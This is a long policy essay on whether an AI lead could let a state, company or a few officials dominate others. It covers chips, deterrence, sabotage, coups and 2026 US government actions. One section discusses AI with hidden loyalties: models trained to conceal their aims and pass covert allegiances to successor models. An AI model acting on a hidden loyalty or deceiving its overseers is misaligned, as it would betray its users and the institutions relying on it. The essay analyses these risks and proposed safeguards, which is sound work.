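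The effect of faster progress on a lead depends on what causes the acceleration. Suppose the front-runner is six months ahead and capability doubles every twelve months, which makes the front-runner 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Progress then becomes four times as fast. If each side's own AI causes all the acceleration and the follower goes through the same stages six months later, the lead stays at six months, but the front-runner becomes 4 times as capable as the follower. If public discoveries speed up both sides equally, the front-runner remains 1.4 times as capable and the lead shrinks to about six weeks.

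Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He had also predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would at some point "go quiet" about their discoveries, which now seems to be happening, at least in part. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The more of its progress a company makes in private, the less its competitors can use that progress to catch up.

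Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the idea that AI at some particular level of capability would beat everything below it. On a numbered scale, AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, a country that built AGI first would gain little of lasting value if another country was about to build it too.

This is a good objection to treating AGI as a finishing line, but Kokotajlo's argument depends instead on how far apart the competitors are. Aschenbrenner gives a similar answer in Situational Awareness (2024), writing that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, since it might separate roughly human-level AI from far better AI. A six-month lead would have that effect if capability doubled every month, but the doubling times that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April 2026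 are much too long for that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a front-runner could get fifteen levels ahead. Pushing the frontier forward may become harder and harder, while a follower can use distillation to learn from existing models, or might steal one. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level would reliably stop a determined and well-resourced state. A government that could neither copy nor steal the leading model might sabotage or attack the data centres that run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI could instead widen the lead by finding ever more efficient algorithms, provided that those discoveries did not themselves become harder too quickly.

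### Chips and the gap with China

Ideas can leak, but a country that lacks chips has to buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture them. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China might produce enough chips of its own and build power stations and data centres faster than the United States. So far, China has not made enough chips, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

American export controls are one reason for the shortage. Chinese laboratories have partly avoided them by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more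 if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad.

A developer that improves more slowly than its rival falls further behind over time. Suppose two developers start level, and one doubles its capability every three months while the other takes four. After a year the slower developer is four months behind, and after two years it is eight months behind.

Automated research would make a shortage of chips more damaging. In Greenblatt's equation, a company with a fifth of its rival's compute and an equally good human team makes progress about half as fast. Once AI does all the research, the researchers run on chips too, so the company with less compute makes progress a fifth as fast. This is true even if it has stolen its rival's best model, unless it can keep copying the rival's discoveries.

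Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models suggests that a rival could gain a lot by copying its methods. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of capability in recent years, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. At typical efficiency, about 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in three months. China has around two million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, so it already has enough chips for training runs of this size. It would also need the methods, and finding them takes many experiments beyond the final run. Export controls therefore slow a rival that has to discover the methods itself much more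 than one that can steal them. This means that how long the American lead lasts depends partly on how well a few companies keep their secrets.

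## Whether a lasting lead would let one state dominate the others

A country that stays well ahead in AI still has to turn its models into power over other countries. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar think this might happen very quickly. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the British research group Forethought, they argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

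MacAskill and Hadshar first ask whom AGI would obey. The simplest option for the project that builds it is to have it obey the project's own governing board, which would then also control whatever the AGI built. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else had much weaker systems. They think the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could still give its power away, for instance by publishing the weights, but that would be its own choice.

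How likely a lasting lead is to bring dominance depends, they write, on the speed, scale and concentration of AI progress. If progress is slow, others have time to respond. If it soon levels off, the resulting AI may not be powerful enough to dominate them. If the leading project relies on outsiders, those outsiders can bargain with it. For example, other countries could threaten war, or withhold components for making chips, until the leader shared its model weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure, while a private company would be easier because its own government could seize it.

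MacAskill and Hadshar also assume that the project can control its AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies this assumption as the main difference between people who expect superintelligence to make its owner dominant and people who expect it to cause human extinction. Even if the assumption holds, MacAskill and Hadshar's note doesn't give enough support for the step from superintelligence to world domination. They call their list of possible feats speculative, and most of the feats would require things that an AI project doesn't have at the start, such as factories, weapons or access to other countries' computers.

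### Economic growth

AI that can do people's jobs turns money into labour. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how good its models are. Aschenbrenner thought growth might reach tens of percent a year once robots could do physical work too. If two equal economies grew at 30% and 3% a year, the faster one would be twice the size of the other after three years and ten times its size after ten.

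To grow that fast, the leader would need enormous numbers of robots, along with the mines, factories and power stations to make and run them. Human workers in existing factories would have to build the first ones. Nothing like this has begun. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures mostly measure the effect of spending on AI, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large".

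Even a much richer country can't simply give orders to a poorer one. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the wealth of North Korea, and they still can't force it to act against its will on issues it cares about. But both Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and a country without them would have more to fear from a neighbour that could spend ten times as much on its army.

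### Military production and new weapons

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

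The Gulf War is good evidence of what better weapons can do once an army has them. But the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, whereas a superintelligence would start with only designs. The war also left the Iraqi government in power.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, stresses how much work separates a design from a working army in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, people would still have to build the factories, and then officials, managers and officers would have to make thousands of small decisions, often while disagreeing and withholding information from one another. Fearon suspects that the state that uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient will gain the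 greatest military benefit, and that this depends more on competent government than on AI. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is office work. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on producing what they sell.

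Those figures don't add up to a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by 50–70%. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by 70–80%. Pimpale's partial answer is that component prices also include a lot of engineering. A star tracker, the device that tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. So a tenfold saving is possible, but only if AI transforms the suppliers too.

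### Cyber operations

Of the ways a state could use an AI lead against its rivals, cyberattacks require it to build the least. An attacker with a good model and enough chips could find a flaw in a rival's software and exploit it the same day.

AI is already finding software flaws much faster than people did. The technology site Clubic reported that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. The count leaves out any flaws that governments are secretly saving for a war.

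Defenders use AI too, and many of the new discoveries come from people who want the flaws fixed, but fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. A country with better AI might know about many weaknesses for months before its rivals repaired them.

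Hendrycks and colleagues think that a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure could give its owner "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. But Fearon thinks that if both sides can break into each other's networks, neither can be sure that its own weapons will work, which should make both more reluctant to attack. He is more worried about a state that could clear every intruder out of its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications. That state's army would have a great advantage until the enemy restored its systems, so it would need forces ready to move at once.

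### Persuasion and strategy

A superintelligence might influence other countries through persuasion. It would have to reach people there through products they already use or through propaganda, and a hostile government could block much of both. Fearon grants that nobody could do much about an AI that could quickly make huge majorities believe anything, but he thinks this is fanciful. He thinks AI-written propaganda is more likely to leave people divided and suspicious of everything they read. That could weaken a rival country without giving anyone control of it.

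The leader could also ask its AI for advice on whom to threaten, whom to bribe and which alliances to break up. This would not require building anything, though officials would have to trust the advice enough to act on it. Fearon points out that even a superintelligence could not predict everything. If a general chooses the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will reveal the choice in advance. A strategist can still do well without perfect predictions, just as a good poker player wins over many hands without seeing the other players' cards. But a government that tries to disarm a nuclear power gets only one attempt, so it can't rely on later successes to make up for a wrong prediction.

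### The objection from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of these routes would be quick. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because users want proof that a system is reliable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will transform the economy over decades, and rivals will have plenty of time to catch up.

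Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that a state's ability to absorb a general-purpose technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. The country with the best models might therefore gain less from them than a rival that used slightly worse models more widely.

One answer is that a state seeking domination needs its AI researchers, weapons designers and army to adopt AI, but not its hospitals and insurance companies. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, and armies change quickly in wartime, as both sides in Ukraine did with drones. Adopting an AI that could do a whole job might also take less reorganisation than adopting electric motors did, because an employer could treat it much like a new member of staff.

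The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. AI's abilities have grown very fast, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that adoption inside AI companies has been fast too. Elsewhere, adoption has been slow. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range over the previous two years. Even in programming, much of the benefit does not reach customers. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September.

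A country's lead in AI could therefore grow much faster than the power it brings. Its rivals would have some warning, because they could see the factories going up, but they might already be too far behind in AI to build the same things. Still, assuming that adoption will stay slow would be risky, since today's figures come from models that still need a lot of human supervision.

### What an attacker would have to defeat

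Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a state that led in AI and wanted to dominate the world would have to deal with all the other nuclear states. Nuclear deterrence works if a state can absorb any attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, even if its army is much weaker than the attacker's. This ability is known as a secure second strike. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may win.

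An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying nearly all the other side's weapons, stopping the order to fire them, or intercepting whatever is launched. The weapons may be in hardened silos, on aircraft, on submarines, or on trucks that move between hiding places. The attacker could also succeed if the other side's surviving leaders were unwilling to retaliate, or if shelters protected the attacker's own population well enough.

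Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, and says it "would simply be no contest". He expects that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sneak up on enemy nuclear forces and sabotage them, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

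Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works in seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale thinks that large groups of satellites could detect them anyway. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint surface wake of a moving submarine, and certain lasers can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. The same radar satellites would also search for missile trucks.

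Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that a defender has many cheap ways to make its submarines and missile trucks harder to find. It can play recordings of submarines underwater, build fake missile trucks, hang netting over roads, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. Few of these measures require good AI. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow them.

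Having more hidden weapons also helps the defender, because an attacker becomes less likely to find and destroy them all. The table gives the attacker's chance of doing so, assuming that the chance is the same for each weapon and that each outcome is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | 10 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

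In reality the results would be correlated. A new sensor might reveal either every submarine or none, which would make complete success more likely than the table suggests. But the attacker could not test the whole operation in advance, so it would have trouble knowing its chances. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining so much data from so many sensors may be computationally impossible, even for a superintelligence. He also expects AI to help with deception, so it may act as what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine".

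### Missile defence and command

An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few it missed. Such defences are extremely expensive at present. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale points out that if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always afford to add more. AI that cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 would reverse the cost ratio, provided missiles still cost $1 million.

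The other side could then stop relying on missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Pimpale's ratio also leaves out decoys, which may cost much less than either missiles or interceptors.

Attacking the command system looks more promising, because AI is improving fastest at hacking. Delaying the order to retaliate would give the attacker more time to hunt for weapons. But nuclear powers keep much of their command equipment off public networks, and some bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real system without giving itself away. Retaliation may not need an order at the time. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the captain opens if the country appears to have been destroyed, and the Soviet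 Union built a system called Perimeter that could set off a response if its leaders were dead.

### How much protection this gives

All these countermeasures take time, and the defender may not have enough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine, whose construction began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031. If AI produced decades of military technology within a few years, a country could not build submarines fast enough to respond. It could still hang up netting and disperse its trucks, but it would first have to know that it was in danger. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice an ocean full of new sensors but might not notice that another country had become much better at analysing the satellite pictures it already had.

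An attacker might also accept destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. American planners have long tried to limit the damage that an enemy could do in a nuclear war, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leading state whose AI could destroy 90% of an enemy's warheads would probably not start a war because of it, but its threats might become more believable, and it could then bid higher in Fearon's auction.

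The sceptics have the stronger argument about large, well-hidden arsenals, unless AI advances much faster than governments can react, but their case is weaker for small arsenals. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent and often has only one at sea, so an attacker might need to find just that one. Deterrence also doesn't directly protect the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons. Unless a nuclear power is willing to risk its own cities for them, a state that leads in AI could dominate those countries while leaving Russia and China alone.

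Trying to preserve deterrence is dangerous in itself. Governments that fear a surprise attack may build more weapons, let junior officers launch them, or prepare to fire as soon as a warning comes in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that shorter decision times could tempt some governments to let AI decide whether to fire. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states to take fewer of these risks the more confident they are that their weapons would survive an attack. A false belief that AI had made those weapons vulnerable could therefore do a lot of harm.

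### Sabotage as deterrence

Rivals may not want to wait to see whether their submarines remain hidden. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, expect them to attack the AI project first. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it would expect others to sabotage the attempt, perhaps by hacking its training runs at first and by bombing its data centres if that failed.

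Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, and AI companies have poor security. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what goes on inside them. The clearest trigger for a response would be a project in which AI did all the research on its own successors.

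MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on acting before a rival finishes building superintelligence. Each state therefore has to know how far the other's project has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China can't observe each other well enough for this, and might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but superintelligence would leave no comparable physical trace.

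Recent experience supports Arnold. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. Foreign spies would probably do worse. AI is also taking over research gradually, so people may be unable to identify the day it started doing all of it.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope. Abecassis fears that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether sabotage would be as reliable as nuclear retaliation and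 whether the victim could tell who was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to be a punishment, because it stops the project whether or not anyone knows who did it. A country that carried on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They add that most forecasts give rivals months or years to act. They also argue that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

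That last point is fair, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage credible. Bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power over something its leaders considered vital. If nuclear weapons can protect a country that has fallen behind in AI, they can also protect the leader's data centres. Hacking is less likely than bombing to start a war, but the damage is easier to repair. Sabotage therefore looks better suited to delaying a rival than to stopping it for good.

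*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making such attacks less tempting. The United States would protect its AI industry against disruption and develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce, so that it could survive a rival's temporary lead.

### Whether the holder would use its advantage

A government that could disarm every rival might decide not to. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when no other country had the atomic bomb. American officers were still discussing such an attack in the 1950s, but President Eisenhower rejected it because of how many people it would kill. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

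AI might weaken that objection. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles could destroy silos with small warheads and little fallout, so a first strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. Governments have often started wars that they expected to kill tens of thousands. A bloodless method, such as disabling the weapons remotely, would weaken the moral restraint further.

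Doubt about whether the plan would work might hold a leader back for longer. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe it and risk losing several American cities if it were wrong. Doing nothing would look much safer, unless the president thought China was about to gain the same ability.

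But the leader could benefit from its advantage without going to war. If other governments believed it could disarm them, they would have reason to give way in any serious dispute, and Pimpale thinks this alone could change the balance of power. If the leader really could disarm them, it would already dominate them in Pettit's sense.

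## How a company or a few officials could hold the advantage

Particular people control a country's AI, although strategists who discuss whether the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage usually treat each country as a single actor. If an AI system could disarm every foreign rival, whoever commanded it, perhaps a president, a general or the head of a company, might also be able to use it against fellow citizens. Those citizens could then be as dominated as people in other countries.

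### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to rule a country, and any of them may refuse an order, leak a secret or go on strike.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described how this limits military coups. He relied on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so support whichever side they expect to win. A small part of an army can therefore succeed if it convinces the rest that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers. The new rulers still need the country to function afterwards. In Ghana, one military government became so unpopular that it handed power back.

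Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. Davidson thinks these countries are more vulnerable to an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. That leader also needs supporters and has to give them reasons they can accept.

A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might depend on very few people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar imagine robots replacing soldiers and AI systems replacing officials. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped with the coup. The government might also stop depending on its citizens for money. Some oil-rich states can neglect their people because their revenue comes from oil rather than from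 taxing citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same.

Power could become just as concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections. Parties use AI systems to help choose their candidates, and these systems favour the technology companies that run them. Voters no longer have jobs, so they support whoever promises the best state benefits. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. These voters might live very comfortably, but, much like Pettit's Roman slave with a gentle master, they would depend on the goodwill of those with power over them.

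Today's AI is far from good enough to let a small group seize power. That would take robots that could fight without soldiers and AI officials that could work without supervision, and most organisations are adopting AI slowly. However, a plotter would not have to wait until AI had replaced every soldier and official. Davidson thinks control of about 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

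### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make a coup easier. One is AI that openly obeys an institution's leaders. Leaders could adopt such AI without planning a coup. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has an obvious reason to want military robots to follow orders, and in a crisis the army may be in a hurry to use them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. Even careful designers would find this difficult, because someone has to decide in advance whose interpretation the robots will follow if a president and a court disagree about what is legal.

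AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while really working for somebody else, most likely a senior person at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in April 2025 the three authors considered this deception basic and easy to discover. They also thought someone would probably notice the tampering because so many people worked on a major model. That protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. A model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to the models it helped to build, so even if an army tested its own systems carefully, the tampering could have happened several model generations earlier.

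Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies use their models internally before they release them, and they may never sell the most dangerous capabilities. Executives could demand unrestricted access, perhaps by arguing that it would make them more productive. Fewer employees would need access once AI did the research. Anthropic's three unreleased models show that insiders already have better AI than the public, and the gap would matter more if progress became very fast.

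These dangers can reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to create hidden loyalties that auditors with weaker AI would miss. Better methods for making AI do what its developers intend would not solve the problem, because some developers might intend to seize power.

### Safeguards and objections

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or build hidden loyalties into AI systems. It recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies use AI from several independent developers, so that hidden loyalties built in by one developer could not affect every weapon.

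To enforce these rules, the proposal calls for independent auditors to inspect models, training data and code. It also calls for security that applies to chief executives as well as junior staff, with several people reviewing important changes. Employees, auditors and legislators from all the main parties should know what the best models can do and, where it is safe, be able to use them. The proposal would make most strategic and political abilities public, but it would put abilities useful for weapons design under the supervision of several government bodies because they are too dangerous to share widely.

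A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. The paper accepts this, but points out that other powerful people would have reason to resist, and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they had an easy opportunity. Even imperfect barriers are therefore worth putting up, because they could deter those leaders.

The rules are also hard to write. If AI had to follow a committee's interpretation of the law, the committee could use it to take over. If AI interpreted the law for itself, it might accept a loophole that no reasonable judge would. Strict rules could also block legitimate work, since an auditor learning to detect hidden loyalties may need to create AI systems that have them for practice. The more the rules slow a company down, the more easily an executive can argue for dropping them.

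Hadshar also worries that some safeguards might only change who succeeds in seizing power. Audits for hidden loyalties, for example, would make a coup by a company's executives harder but would do little to stop a president whom the army's AI openly obeyed. She therefore prefers measures that help against many kinds of plotter, such as giving courts, legislatures and journalists access to frontier AI.

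Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose from such a concentration of power and should therefore resist it. Hadshar takes this seriously but replies that events could move too fast, that people might not notice what was happening or might be preoccupied with a war or mass unemployment, and that rising investment returns could keep many wealthy people content.

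Singh's account of coups supports Hadshar here. Most soldiers may oppose a coup and still go along with it because each thinks the others have accepted it. People's shared interests protect them only if they can see what is happening and know that others will act with them. They probably can if AI progress is slow and public, but the objection is much weaker if a few people make rapid progress in secret.

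### A company or a government as holder

A company that leads in AI has the models and the experts, but it has no army and no legal right to use force. To take over a country, it would have to build weapons in secret, break into the state's systems or sell the army products with hidden loyalties to the company. Forethought imagines a company that builds a huge robot workforce and uses it to make weapons when the government tries to break the company up. But the government would have plenty of time to notice the factories this required, unless AI progress was extremely fast.

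A government already has soldiers, police and a claim to people's obedience, but it mostly lacks frontier AI of its own. It could get it by merging the leading companies into one national project, which might also better protect the models' weights from foreign spies. But the merger would leave no competing developers able to check the project's models, and it could give a few officials exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson and his co-authors therefore oppose merging the companies unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

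People are safer when an AI company and the government can restrain each other. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI soon signed its own contract for work on classified systems. A company's conditions can therefore restrain a government only if its competitors insist on similar ones.

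### Whether a government can always step in

People who worry little about powerful AI companies often assume that a government could step in whenever it had to. The Trump administration tested this assumption in 2026. On 2 June, the president signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

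The department's letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complied by switching off both models for every customer. Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

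In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July both models were back. Anthropic promised to let officials test future models before release.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the normal procedure. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

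These events show that the US government can act very quickly. It needed only one letter to take away a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. But Anthropic obeyed, and the order left the company with its weights and chips and did not stop its American employees from using the models. We therefore learn little from it about whether officials could stop a company's leaders from misusing AI internally, as Davidson and his co-authors fear they might.

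Officials also have to know there is a problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a way around Fable's safeguards. Outsiders could find that weakness because Anthropic had released the model. They can't test a company's best model if the company keeps it secret, and a promise of testing before release doesn't apply to a model the company never plans to release.

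The government's legal powers were doubtful too. Just Security argued that the president could not require licences without authority from Congress and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called export-control law a strained fit for the June order, partly because the administration had withdrawn the rule covering model weights a year earlier. But the law can protect a company only if the company is willing to go to court. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with the government could have disrupted those plans.

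By October, people outside the government could not easily check how it was using its new influence. Adam Conner had already raised this concern in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration finished its "voluntary" framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as licensing in practice.

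In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC quotes a White House official who denied that the White House approves companies' releases. But CNBC's sources said that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models first.

Conner warns that a president could secretly give the best models to one political party before an election and deny them to the other, though he offers no evidence that this has happened. Still, if nobody could detect or prevent it, the president would have the kind of unchecked power that Pettit calls domination. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

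### Who has the votes at Anthropic

If governments can't reliably see what happens inside AI companies, it matters who can overrule the people running them. Anthropic's filing for its public share sale in October 2026 shows in unusual detail who has that power at one leading company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the company's five classes of shares. The details about employees' votes come from *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026), which described the company's plans a month earlier.

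| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees | Tie-breaking votes on some issues | No |
| F | Seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
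| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares out of a total of roughly 17 billion, so together they own about 10% of the company. The total is implied by the 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, that Anthropic has put into a public benefit fund. If the founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the votes.

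No founder can use those votes alone. If most of the seven can't agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The arrangement ends when fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days. One co-founder, Ben Mann, is not part of the group, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

The trust is another check on the founders, because it chooses most of the directors. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. The trust's power does not expire, though it can be amended.

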